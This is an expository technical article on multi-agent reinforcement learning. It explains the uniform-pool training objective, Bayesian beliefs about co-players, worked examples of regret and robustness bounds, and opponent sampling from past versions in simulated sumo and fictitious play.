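# Training an agent against a uniformly sampled pool of fixed co-players: what the objective rewards and how robust it makes the agent

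## The objective and the problem it answers

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share one environment, so each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Often an agent will later have to deal with others it never met in training, and one common way to prepare it is to let it practise with a pool of fixed co-players. Researchers collect a set of policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and freeze them. One agent, the ego agent, then learns by playing many episodes, each with a co-player drawn from the pool at random with equal probability. "Co-player" here means any other agent in the game, whether a rival, a teammate, or a bit of both. Usage in the field is loose, and *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*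 (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) uses "opponent" for all of them, friendly or not.

Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, would be simpler, as would letting two agents learn side by side, but either method can produce an agent that does well with its training partners and badly with anyone else. An example from the philosopher David Lewis shows why. In his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, local calls were once cut off without warning after three minutes. As *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* retells it, the townspeople could have adopted either of two conventions, that the original caller rings back or that the person called does. Each works if both people follow it. If the caller follows the first and the other person follows the second, both dial and get a busy line, and if they follow the opposite conventions, both wait for a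 call.

A convention here is one of several ways to coordinate, each of which works only if both sides follow it. An agent that trains only with itself settles on one and never encounters the others. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) describes self-play policies as acquiring such conventions, and cites Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards. Hanabi policies that score well together fail with partners trained separately.

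Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much agents' scores fall when they play with partners they did not train with. They trained pairs of agents to play laser tag on a small grid, where an agent earns a point by hitting the other twice with its beam. They repeated the training several times, changing only the random seed, and then paired agents from different runs. These new partners differed from the original ones about as little as unfamiliar partners could. Pairs that had trained together scored 30.44 points between them on average, while pairs from different runs scored 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On a larger map, where each agent saw less of the whole, the loss was 71.7%.

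The loss does not occur in every game. Lanctot and colleagues found almost none (0.3% and 2.2%) in two other grid games, one about gathering apples and one about reaching a destination, presumably because neither requires coordination. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that five driving agents, trained separately by self-play, did about as well with one another as with copies of themselves. This is more surprising, because one would expect driving to depend on many conventions. Perhaps the layout of the roads already settles most of what two drivers would otherwise have to agree on. Whether self-play agents do worse with strangers therefore has to be checked game by game.

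### The game and the formula

*Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2020) states the pool method in a form that fits competitive, cooperative and mixed games. The setting is a partially observable stochastic game. At every time step, each agent picks an action and receives its own reward. The current state and all the agents' actions determine the probabilities of the next state. The game is partially observable because an agent sees only its own observation, not the full state. In one of the paper's games, about foraging on a 20-by-20 grid, the ego agent sees four cells in every direction while its co-player sees everything.

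The authors lump all the co-players together as one combined agent and assume a set Π of K fixed policies for it, here written π₁ to π_K. In slightly simpler notation than theirs, the goal is then to find

$$\arg\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k\sim\,\mathcal{U}(\Pi)}\big[G\big],\qquad G=r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^{2}r_3+\dots+\gamma^{H-1}r_H$$

The parameters θ, usually the weights of a neural network, determine the ego agent's policy. G is the return, the discounted sum of the ego agent's rewards r₁ to r_H over an episode of H steps. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps later counts a little over a third as much. 𝔼 denotes an average over everything left to chance, and 𝒰(Π) is the uniform distribution over the pool, which gives each policy probability 1/K. The co-player keeps its policy for the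 whole episode. The ego agent never observes the number k that identifies the co-player, either in training or afterwards.

Written out, with J(θ, k) for the ego agent's expected return against co-player k, the quantity to maximise is a plain average:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(\theta,k)$$

so a point gained with one co-player makes up for a point lost with another.

This is standard practice in ad hoc teamwork, the study of cooperation with unfamiliar teammates without prior coordination. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) states the same objective and says that methods in the field commonly use it, though the exact version varies. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) describes training a finite population of partners, then training a best response to partners sampled uniformly from that population, as an established paradigm. Both papers deal with cooperative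 games, where all agents share one reward, and *ConventionPlay* leaves out the discount, but the formula is otherwise the one above. Both papers argue that this objective falls short.

### Why freeze, why draw once, why equal weights

Freezing is there to give the learner a target that stays put. When several agents learn at once, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains, an agent's expected return can change while its own policy stands still, simply because the others have updated theirs. The convergence guarantees of single-agent reinforcement learning then no longer hold. Suppose instead that co-player k is frozen and, to keep the notation short, that it sees the full state s and takes action b with probability π_k(b | s). If P gives the game's own transition probabilities, the ego agent's chance of getting from s to s′ by taking action a is

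$$P_k(s' \mid s,a)=\sum_{b}\pi_k(b \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a,b)$$

Nothing on the right-hand side changes during training. The co-player is therefore part of the ego agent's environment, and Lanctot and colleagues conclude that any reinforcement learning algorithm can then be used. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) acknowledges that this simplifies the problem but objects that it is unrealistic, because real co-players keep learning from recent experience.

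With several frozen co-players instead of one, the co-player's number, k, becomes a hidden part of the state, which is drawn at random at the start of the episode and then stays the same. The problem is still stationary, but it is now partially observable even if the ego agent can see everything else. Papoudakis and colleagues also describe each frozen policy as a separate task, so that the agent has to work out which task it faces. A frozen policy's parameters are fixed, but if it has a memory, it can still respond within an episode to what the ego agent has just done. Sriraman and colleagues include such co-players in their pool on purpose.

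Freezing co-players does not by itself prepare an agent for unfamiliar ones, because an agent trained against a single frozen co-player can fit itself to that one as closely as any self-play agent fits its copies. The pool has to provide the variety. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) compares training with a varied pool to data augmentation, the practice of training an image classifier on altered copies of its pictures so that it learns to ignore the alterations.

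The co-player is drawn only once per episode so that the ego agent can learn how that co-player behaves and adapt. Suppose the line in the telephone example drops ten times in one episode. If the same person is at the other end throughout, the first failed attempt to reconnect reveals which convention that person follows, and the agent can get the remaining nine right. If a new person were drawn after every drop, the agent would learn nothing from the first failure about the next person, and could only choose the action most likely to work across the pool each time. The 2018 paper on modelling intentions likewise shuffled partners only between episodes, on the grounds that this also works for policies with memory.

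Equal weights have the weakest justification of the three, which is that nobody knows whom the agent will meet and so nobody has grounds for favouring one member of the pool. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) calls uniform beliefs tempting for this reason. It also mentions the argument that the starting weights might hardly matter, because a few observations can quickly change an agent's beliefs. Its experiments went against that argument. They compared ten automatic ways of computing the weights and found that the choice can significantly affect long-term performance, by an amount that depends on how far ahead the agent plans. *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2019) reports the same for repeated interactions. The agents in these experiments held explicit beliefs about which policy they faced and used them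 to plan. A neural network trained on a pool does neither explicitly, so the finding carries over only by analogy. The analogy is close, though, because how often a co-player appears in training plays the role of the prior belief.

The formula also weights every policy equally, even when some are near-duplicates, so a behaviour shared by several policies counts more. Jiang, Yu and Lu (2021), in *Metric Policy Representations for Opponent Modeling*, tested on a football game whose pool of four shooters deliberately included one shooter twice, so half of the uniform draws give the same behaviour. Pools produced by a learning algorithm can be skewed in this way unintentionally. Sriraman and colleagues built a simple matching game in which some conventions were much easier to find than others, and the resulting pool was heavily skewed. When they instead sampled a convention uniformly and then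 a policy uniformly from those that follow it, the ego agent's normalised return rose by up to 40%. Their test co-players were spread evenly over the conventions, which favours training that is spread the same way.

The ego agent needs memory because it isn't told which co-player it is paired with. If it reacted only to its current observation, it would have to treat co-players alike whenever they looked alike. Wang and colleagues therefore let the ego agent act on its whole history of states and actions, while its teammates in their formal model see only the current state. In practice this usually means a recurrent policy, a network that carries information forward from one step to the next. Sriraman and colleagues point out that even an agent with memory may get less reward with a given partner than a specialist would, since it has to adapt during the game.

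### The training loop

Put together, the procedure looks like this.

1. Collect K policies for the co-player's role, hand-written or trained beforehand, and freeze them.
2. At the start of an episode, draw one of them with probability 1/K. Clear the ego agent's memory and do not reveal the draw.
3. Let them play. At every step each agent receives its observation and picks an action, and the game moves on and pays out its rewards.
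4. Record what the ego agent observed, did and earned.
5. Use the record to adjust θ with an ordinary reinforcement learning update. Leave the co-player as it is.
6. Go back to step 2 until the training budget runs out.

Implementations differ slightly. Papoudakis and colleagues run ten games in parallel, each with its own draw, and update θ at regular intervals within the episode. Jiang and colleagues draw one co-player and play a batch of episodes with it before drawing again, which leaves the long-run average the same. In two of their three games, Papoudakis and colleagues train for 10 million time steps, with episodes of at most 50 steps and ten policies in the pool, so the agent plays at least 200,000 episodes, or about 20,000 with each co-player.

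### What counts as doing well

A return means little until one knows what was possible. A low score may show that the ego agent played badly, or that its co-player was hopeless and nobody could have done better. Hence the idea of a best response: a policy that earns the highest possible return against a given co-player, or against a given mixture of them. Regret is the distance from it,

$$\text{regret}(\theta,k)=\max_{\pi}J(\pi,k)-J(\theta,k)$$

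where J(π, k) is the expected return of any policy π against co-player k. If the best response earns 10 with some co-player and the ego agent earns 7, its regret is 3.

Cross-play pairs agents that were not trained together, as Lanctot and colleagues did in laser tag. (Wang and colleagues instead use "self-play" for pairing a teammate with its best response and "cross-play" for pairing that teammate with the ego agent.) Researchers often put the scores in a square table, with self-play on the diagonal and cross-play elsewhere. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) treats a widening gap between self-play and cross-play scores as a recognised sign of poor coordination in Hanabi. Two of its policies scored far higher in self-play than an imitator of human play, but coordinated poorly when paired with that imitator.

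Held-out co-players are policies that researchers exclude from training and use only for testing. Not every study has them. Papoudakis and colleagues report their main returns from games against the ten training policies, so these returns show how well an agent can do with that pool but not how well it would do with other co-players.

How well an agent does with unseen co-players depends heavily on how much they differ from those it trained with. In one of Jiang and colleagues' games, a defender guards a target and chases the attacker only when the attacker comes within a set distance. The ego agent trained against defenders with distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.75 and 1.0, and the test defender used 0.5, which was new but lay between two of the training distances. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) used a harder test, grouping partners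 by the procedure that produced them and pairing each agent with new partners from both its own training procedure and the others. The procedures included population-based training, in which a group of agents learns together, and Fictitious Co-Play, which pools copies saved at different stages of training. The performance of agents trained on partners from either of these depended on which procedure had produced their new partners, while that of agents trained with deliberately delayed and inconsistent partners did not. A good score with held-out co-players may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent will do with co-players that somebody else made in another way.

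The objective is an average over K frozen policies, so it gives no weight to co-players that keep learning or that are trained specifically to beat the ego agent. An agent could reach the highest possible average on its pool and still lose every game to an opponent trained to beat it. Papoudakis and colleagues leave agents that aim to deceive and exploit to future work.

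## What the average rewards, worked through by hand

Training against a uniformly sampled pool of K co-players is mathematically the same as training against a single co-player that plays a mixed strategy, which is a rule that picks one of several policies at random and then follows it. Here, the rule is the uniform draw at the start of each episode. *Learning to Play Against Any Mixture of Opponents* (Smith, Anthony and colleagues, 2020) defines a mixture of opponents in the same way. The average return over the pool is therefore the expected return against the uniform mixture, and a policy that maximises this average is a best response to that mixture. It need not be a best response to any individual member of the pool.

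### The belief behind the best response

How should an agent use what it sees? Suppose for simplicity that it observes all of the co-player's actions. Write c_τ for the co-player's action at step τ and h_τ for everything that happened before it. At the start, each pool member has probability 1/K. The probability of a whole history, given co-player k, is a product of the co-player's action probabilities, the ego agent's own action probabilities and the game's transition probabilities. Only the co-player's action probabilities depend on k, since nobody tells the ego agent whom it faces and the game's rules are the same for everyone. Under Bayes' rule the other factors cancel, which leaves the belief

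$$b_t(k)=\frac{\frac1K\prod_{\tau<t}\pi_k(c_\tau\mid h_\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac1K\prod_{\tau<t}\pi_j(c_\tau\mid h_\tau)}\;\propto\;\frac1K\prod_{\tau<t}\pi_k(c_\tau\mid h_\tau)$$

For example, suppose two co-players choose between Left and Right at every step, one choosing Left with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.5. After two Lefts the products are 0.81 and 0.25, so the belief in the first co-player is 0.81/1.06, or about 0.76. If a Right follows, the products become 0.081 and 0.125, and the belief drops to about 0.39. An agent that sees only part of the game updates its belief in the same way, but it has to use the probabilities of its own observations, which are harder to compute.

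*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* proves that this belief eventually yields correct predictions of the co-player's future behaviour, provided that the co-player keeps one policy, that this policy is among those considered, and that every policy considered starts with a nonzero probability. The agent can predict correctly without knowing which policy it faces. In the paper's example, two possible co-players both cooperate for as long as the agent does, and differ only in how likely they are to stop cooperating for good after the agent has defected (0.1 or 0.5). An agent that always cooperates will never tell them apart, but it can still predict correctly that its co-player will cooperate.

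With the belief in hand, the value of a history h is

$$V(h)=\max_a\sum_k b(k\mid h)\sum_c \pi_k(c\mid h)\;\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma V(h')\big]$$

where h′ is the history one step later and the expectation covers whatever chance remains in the game. The longer history brings a new belief with it. An action that reveals the co-player's policy makes V(h′) larger on average, and can therefore be the best choice even if it pays less now. This is why the optimum gathers information first and then exploits it. The reward needs no added bonus for exploring, because, as *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* points out, exploration is already implicit in the calculation.

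Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* why ordinary training should push a neural network towards this optimum. Co-players who often produce a history h are over-represented among the training episodes that begin with h. In the long run, the share of these episodes played with co-player k equals the correct belief in k after h. An update that improves the agent's average return after h therefore improves its return under the correct belief.

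In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four two-option gambling tasks, in episodes of 20 steps. They chose tasks for which they could compute the optimum, and the trained recurrent networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from it. These tasks are much simpler than a game with another agent in it, so the result shows that ordinary training can find the optimum, not that it usually will. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) studies agents paired with partners of differing competence, some of whom act at random far more often than others. We would expect the qualification in its title from the theory, since a belief about the partner is useful only if it can change what the agent does.

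### Ten rounds of matching

Now suppose the ego agent plays ten rounds with a co-player from a pool of two: always-Left, which plays Left in every round, and always-Right, which plays Right. In each round both choose a side at the same time, the agent gets 1 point if the sides match, and then it sees what the co-player chose. Points are not discounted.

An agent that always plays Left earns 10 with one co-player and 0 with the other, an average of 5. An agent with memory can guess in the first round and copy the co-player from then on. It earns half a point on average in the first round and 9 in the rest, for an average of 9.5. An agent told the co-player's identity in advance would earn 10. Training cannot close this half-point gap, because an agent without that information has to guess in the first round.

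If the game drew a new co-player every round, every agent would average 5, with or without memory. If an agent kept using the belief formula, the product for each pool member would be zero once the agent had seen both a Left and a Right, and the formula would become zero divided by zero. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* gives this case as an example of where the product rule fails.

In this game the agent sees the co-player's choice whatever it does itself. We can change the game so that the agent may sit out any round for a guaranteed 0.6 points, but then sees nothing. A guess in the first round is worth only 0.5 points on average, so an agent that looked one round ahead would sit out, learn nothing, do the same in every later round, and end with 6 points. The best policy guesses in the first round, giving up 0.1 points on average to find out which co-player it faces, and again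 averages 9.5 points in total. If there were only one round, sitting out would be best, because the agent would have no later round in which to use the information.

The same change shows why blending specialists does not always give a best response to the mixture. Smith and colleagues trained a separate specialist against each co-player, then averaged the values that the specialists assign to each action, weighted by the current belief. They prove that this average is exact when the game has a single state, so that nothing the agent does affects what comes later. In longer games it is an approximation, because each specialist's values are calculated as if the agent will know its co-player from the next step on. In the game above, the averaged value of sitting out the first round is 0.6 + 9 = 9.6, and the value of guessing is 0.5 + 9 = 9.5. The blended agent sits out, learns nothing, and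 faces the same comparison in every later round, so it also ends with 6. Smith and colleagues recognise the problem and give a corrected version, but it needs a complete model of the game and of every opponent.

### Copies and payoffs act as weights

With a second copy of always-Left in the pool, the best agent opens with Left. It earns 10, 10 and 9 with the three members, an average of 9.67. Opening with Right would earn 9, 9 and 10, an average of 9.33. In the original pool the two openings tied, and an agent that opened at random would have averaged 9.5 with either co-player. Adding the duplicate has the same effect as keeping the pool of two and drawing always-Left with probability 2/3. In general, a policy with m copies in a pool of K has weight m/K.

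The effect is small here because one round is enough to identify the co-player and a bad opening has no lasting consequences. An agent without memory would always play Left and earn 10, 10 and 0. In other settings, a bad opening can hurt even an agent that learns quickly. The starting weights mattered in the experiments of Albrecht and colleagues even though the agent often identified the other player's policy after three to five rounds, and usually within 20. By then its first moves had already influenced the other player's behavior. For instance, one of the generated policies follows an agreed sequence of moves until the agent departs from it, then switches permanently to its safest strategy.

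The problem of copies is well known to researchers who compare finished agents. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, argue that a redundant copy of a task or an agent should not change an evaluation, and note that a uniform average fails this requirement. They instead take the weights from the equilibrium of a game between agents and tasks. Near-copies are harder to handle than exact copies. A policy that plays Left 99% of the time is not a copy of always-Left, but it adds almost the same weight to the same behaviour. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, construct weights that similar items share. These weights are equal when all items are equally far apart.

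Their method requires the user to choose a measure of distance, which is hard to do for co-players. Two policies may act differently in nearly every situation and still require the same response, while two others may differ in a single early move and require very different responses. Drawing a convention first and then a policy that follows it, as in the previous section, avoids this choice only if somebody can list the conventions.

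Researchers may also want the copies. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that an evaluation that ignores copies loses a useful way to give important tasks more weight. For a pool, this objection is sound if the researchers know whom the agent will meet. For example, if two thirds of its future partners play Left, the pool with two Lefts is better. The objection is much weaker when the copies are an accident of the algorithm that made the pool.

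Larger payoffs also give a co-player more weight in the average. Suppose a match with the Right player pays 10 points and a match with the Left player pays 1. In the pool of two, opening with Left earns 10 points with the Left player and 90 with the Right player, while opening with Right earns 9 and 100, so the best agent opens with Right. Multiplying all payoffs with a co-player by ten has the same effect on the optimum as adding nine more copies of that co-player. The weight depends on how much the agent's choices can change the payoff, so a fixed bonus of 100 points in every episode with the Left player would not change the optimal agent's decisions, though it might still disturb learning.

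*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) describes the same imbalance in agents that learn many tasks at once. Tasks with larger returns have more influence on what the agent learns, even when other tasks matter just as much. Pools of mixed skill presumably have this problem too. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), for instance, draws one partner per episode uniformly from a pool of 16, some of them half-trained. If nobody can earn much with a weak partner, good and bad play with that partner will differ by only a few points, which will hardly change the average.

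### A rare co-player and a large loss

In this example, the pool has ten co-players, nine of type A and one of type B. Action a earns a reward of 1 against A and −5 against B. Action b earns 0 against both. The agent makes only one decision, so it can't find out which type it faces before acting.

Action a earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average and action b earns 0, so the uniform-pool objective selects a. An agent that maximises its worst-case return selects b, because any chance of playing a gives it an expected loss against B. A third criterion, minimax regret, minimises the largest regret. If the agent plays a with probability p, its regret is 1 − p against A, where the best possible return is 1, and 5p against B, where the best possible return is 0. As p grows, the first regret falls and the second rises, so the larger of the two is smallest when 1 − p = 5p, which gives p = 1/6.

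| Criterion | Probability of a | Return against A | Return against B | Average return | Average regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average return | 1 | 1 | −5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Highest worst-case return | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Smallest largest regret | 1/6 | 0.17 | −0.83 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Each of these answers is right for some purpose. If the agent will play many games against a population that is nine tenths A, action a earns the most. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) recommends worst-case return for tasks where falling below some level is unacceptable, such as surgery, and regret when the aim is to avoid choices that turn out far worse than the best possible. Training for either criterion means giving more weight to the co-players with which the agent does badly by that criterion.

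Adding one co-player to the pool can stop worst-case return from distinguishing between a and b. If every action returns −10 against that co-player, the worst case is −10 whatever the agent does. Regret against that co-player is always zero, so minimax regret still gives 1/6, and a still has the higher average return.

The choice of a also depends on how many A's are in the pool. With nine A's and one B, the total over the pool is 9 − 5 = 4 in favour of a. With four A's and one B, it is 4 − 5 = −1, and the same training procedure produces an agent that plays b, even though the game and the range of behaviour in the pool are unchanged. If the A's are near-duplicates from repeated runs of a learning algorithm, the number of runs determines whether the agent risks losing 5 points.

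An average score of 0.4 does not show any of this, because an agent that earned 0.4 with every co-player would have the same score. Listing the return for each co-player removes the ambiguity with little extra work, at least for the co-players in the pool.

Memory would limit the loss without removing it. Suppose the agent plays this game ten times with the same co-player and learns its type after the first game. Opening with action a earns 10 against A and −5 against B, which averages 8.5. Opening with action b earns 9 and 0, which averages 8.1. The best agent still opens with action a and loses 5 points to B, but only in the first game.

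### Regret and the guarantee inside the pool

The row for action a in the table has both the highest average return and the lowest average regret. This is no coincidence. Let M_k be the return of the best response against co-player k. The average regret is then

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[M_k-J(\theta,k)\big]=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}M_k-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}J(\theta,k)$$

The average of the M_k depends on the pool and the game but not on θ, so raising the average return by a point lowers the average regret by a point, and a policy that maximises average return also minimises average regret. Wang and colleagues show this for cooperative games with any fixed weighting of a fixed pool, and the argument doesn't depend on cooperation. The equivalence doesn't hold for worst cases, because M_k differs between co-players, so the agent's return can be lowest against one co-player and its regret highest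 against another. This is why maximising worst-case return and minimising worst-case regret gave different answers in the example.

The smallest possible average regret is often above zero. In the matching game it is 0.5. Wang and colleagues give a one-step example in which two agents each fetch one of two objects and succeed only if they fetch different ones. If one possible teammate always takes the first object and another always takes the second, no policy can have zero regret with both.

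A low average regret does give a guarantee about each pool member, though a weak one. Call the average regret ε. No single regret can be negative, since M_k is by definition the most that anyone can earn against co-player k. The regret against one member j is therefore at most the sum of them all:

$$\text{regret}(\theta,j)\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{regret}(\theta,k)=K\varepsilon$$

The example shows that this bound can't be tightened in general, because there ε is 0.5, K is 10, and the regret against B is exactly 10 × 0.5 = 5. The bound gets weaker as the pool grows. With a pool of 16, an average regret of 1 point allows a regret of 16 points with one partner, if the agent plays perfectly with the other fifteen. If the pool contains m copies of a policy, each adds the same regret to the total, so the bound for that policy tightens to Kε/m.

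The agent may also meet the same co-players in different proportions after training. If it meets co-player k with probability q_k, its average regret is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}q_k\,\text{regret}(\theta,k)\;\le\;K\,\max_k(q_k)\,\varepsilon$$

With equal proportions, the largest q is 1/K and the right-hand side is ε. If the agent always meets the same member, the largest q is 1 and the bound is Kε again. Suppose half of the agent's encounters in the example are with B and the rest are spread evenly over the nine A's. The bound is then 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5, which equals the agent's actual average loss, since it loses 5 points half the time.

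A game can fall well short of these limits. In a simple soccer game on a grid, Smith and colleagues trained an agent against an equal mixture of five frozen opponents, then tested it on 860 different mixtures of the same five. Their blend of specialists, which they could reweight for each mixture, did slightly better overall than this agent, an improvement they call incremental. Training with the wrong weights therefore apparently lowered performance only slightly in that game.

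Using the guarantee requires knowing M_k, which in most games must be estimated by training. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork, estimates it separately for each teammate, usually by training an agent against each one and taking the highest return that any of these agents achieved with that teammate. If the estimate is too low, the measured regret is too low as well. If the measured regret is negative, the step that gave Kε no longer holds for the measured numbers.

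### Co-players outside the pool

Everything so far concerns members of the pool. For a stranger who behaves much like one of them, Villin and colleagues prove a bound. They compare two policies in every situation, add up the differences between their action probabilities, and take the largest total as the distance between the policies. Let the stranger be within distance δ of pool member k, let the episode have H steps without discounting, and let r_max be the largest reward in a single step. Then the ego agent's return with the stranger differs from its return with k by less than

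$$\frac{\delta\,H^{2}\,r_{\max}}{2}$$

The bound contains H² because a small difference in behaviour at one step can change both the reward at that step and all the reward that follows. If rewards are never negative and n steps remain, the remaining reward can vary by at most n × r_max. A distance of δ means that the two policies disagree about at most δ/2 of probability, so this step adds at most δ × n × r_max / 2 to the gap. Adding this up over all H steps gives δ × r_max × H(H + 1)/4, which is never more than the bound above. If rewards can also be negative, the remaining reward can vary by more, and H² in the published bound has to become H(H + 1).

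The bound is weak at realistic distances. Villin and colleagues use a three-round prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The largest reward in a round is 5, for defecting against a cooperator, so nobody can earn more than 15. They test with strangers up to a distance of 0.5 from the training co-players. With two actions, this allows the probability of cooperating to differ by up to 0.25. The bound is then 0.5 × 9 × 5 / 2 = 11.25, so an agent that earns 12 with a pool member is guaranteed only 0.75 with the stranger. The sharper version for non-negative rewards gives 7.5, which is half of the maximum.

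The published bound is less informative in longer games. In an episode of 50 steps with non-negative rewards, it is smaller than the largest possible return only if δ is below 0.04. In a game with two actions, this means the two co-players' probabilities of playing each action must differ by less than 0.02. The actual change can be much smaller than the bound. In the matching game, a co-player who plays Left with probability 0.99 is at distance 0.02 from always-Left, and the bound allows a change of 1 point over ten rounds. An agent that opens with Left and then copies the co-player's last move loses about 0.19 points.

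The bound also does not protect the average return with strangers. As Villin and colleagues point out, the strangers might all resemble the pool member with whom the agent does worst, so the average return with them can be as low as the worst return in the pool, or lower by the amount of the bound.

A co-player unlike any in the pool can create situations that never arose in training. How the agent behaves in those situations doesn't affect its score, because the expected return sums the returns of all possible histories, each weighted by its probability, and a history that no pool member can produce has a weight of zero. The agent's behaviour after such a history depends on how its network happens to generalise, as Ortega and colleagues note for trained networks in general.

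In the matching game, two agents can earn the same average against the pool but score very differently against a new co-player. Both agents open with Left. One then copies the co-player's previous move in every round, and the other copies the co-player's first move for the rest of the episode. Against always-Left and always-Right, they behave identically and average 9.5, the highest average possible. Against a co-player who plays Left once and Right from then on, the agent that copies the previous move misses only the second round and earns 9, while the other earns 1.

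## Pools made of an agent's own past: simulated sumo and fictitious play

In competitive games, the easiest source of co-players is the agent's own training run. Each saved copy can serve as a frozen opponent, and the copies range from beginners to near-equals. The pool grows as the agent learns. Between additions, an agent that samples opponents uniformly maximises the uniform-pool objective, but each addition changes the average it maximises.

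### Simulated sumo

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) studied how far back in training to go when choosing past versions of an agent as its opponents. The agents control simulated wrestlers in a round ring, and each tries to knock the other down or push it out. One type of wrestler is an "ant" with four legs and eight motorised joints, and the other is a humanoid with 17 joints. The winner gains 1,000 points and the loser loses 1,000. In a draw, both lose 1,000. Untrained agents almost never win by chance, so for the first 500 training iterations they also earned a shrinking bonus for behaviours such as standing up and staying near the centre.

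The authors had already seen trouble in another of their games, a race between two ants. When each ant trained only against the other's latest version, one of them got ahead early and the other never recovered. Training against random older versions was more stable. To measure the effect in sumo, they drew the version number of each opponent from

$$\mathrm{Uniform}(\delta v,\;v)$$

where v is the number of the latest version and δ sets how far back the draw can reach. They tried four values. At δ = 1.0 the agent meets only the latest version, at 0.8 the latest fifth of the history, at 0.5 the latest half, and at 0.0 all of it.

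They then matched the four agents against one another. Since an agent's strength fluctuates during training, they compared agents that had trained for equally long and averaged the win rates over 30 checkpoints, taken every 100 iterations after the first 3,000. Each win rate came from 800 episodes. Where the percentages below don't add up to 100, the remaining games were draws.

| Opponents in training | δ | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
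|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1.0 | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Latest fifth | 0.8 | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Latest half | 0.5 | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| Whole history | 0.0 | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Training against the latest version alone gave the lowest win rate with both bodies. Sampling opponents from the whole history worked best for the ant, while sampling from the latest half worked best for the humanoid. Bansal and colleagues suggest this is because an ant moving at random in a small ring is still a decent opponent, whereas a humanoid moving at random falls over within a few steps.

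When opponents are drawn uniformly from the whole history, a sixth of those drawn at iteration 3,000 come from the first 500 iterations, when the humanoids were still earning a bonus for standing. With δ = 0.5, none come from that period. Nearly every policy beats an opponent that falls over unaided, so including one hardly changes which policy has the best average, but it does use up training games.

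The evidence against the latest-version rule is weaker than it appears from the ranking. Three of the four ant agents are within two points of each other on wins. Among the humanoids, the agent trained on the whole history lost slightly more often overall than the one trained on the latest version, although it won their direct matches by 55% to 37%. There is stronger evidence that the best window depends on the body. All of these opponents came from the same training procedure, so the experiment gives little evidence about how the wrestlers would do against opponents made in another way.

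### Cycling and forgetting

An agent that trains only against its latest version can cycle through strategies without making progress, even though each version beats the one before it. In rock-paper-scissors, if the agent plays Rock, its next version learns Paper, the next learns Scissors, and the next learns Rock again. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2020) use this example in *TLeague*, their paper on a software framework for competitive training, to show how a late policy "forgets" how to beat an early one. The problem arises in non-transitive games, where A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. Training against the latest version works well in transitive games, according to Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*.

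Neural networks can also forget because of how they are trained, regardless of the game. Qin, Pang and Yu (2019) point out in *Improving Fictitious Play Reinforcement Learning with Expanding Models* that training adjusts all of a network's weights, so learning to beat a new opponent can overwrite what the network had learned about an old one. This can happen even if a single policy could beat both opponents. Keeping old opponents in the pool helps with both problems, because the agent loses points as soon as it can no longer beat them.

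### Fictitious play

The idea of responding to the whole history is much older than deep learning. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player records how often the other has used each strategy and at every step plays a best response to those frequencies.

Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors responds to its own record in this way, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, and changes moves whenever the new move is equally good. It starts with Rock, plays Paper twice and Scissors three times, then repeats a cycle of three Rocks, three Papers and three Scissors. The share of each move in the record approaches a third, which is the game's equilibrium. After n moves, the best response to the record earns exactly 1/n points per game, or 0.01 after 100 moves. However, the player's latest move on its own always loses to some other move.

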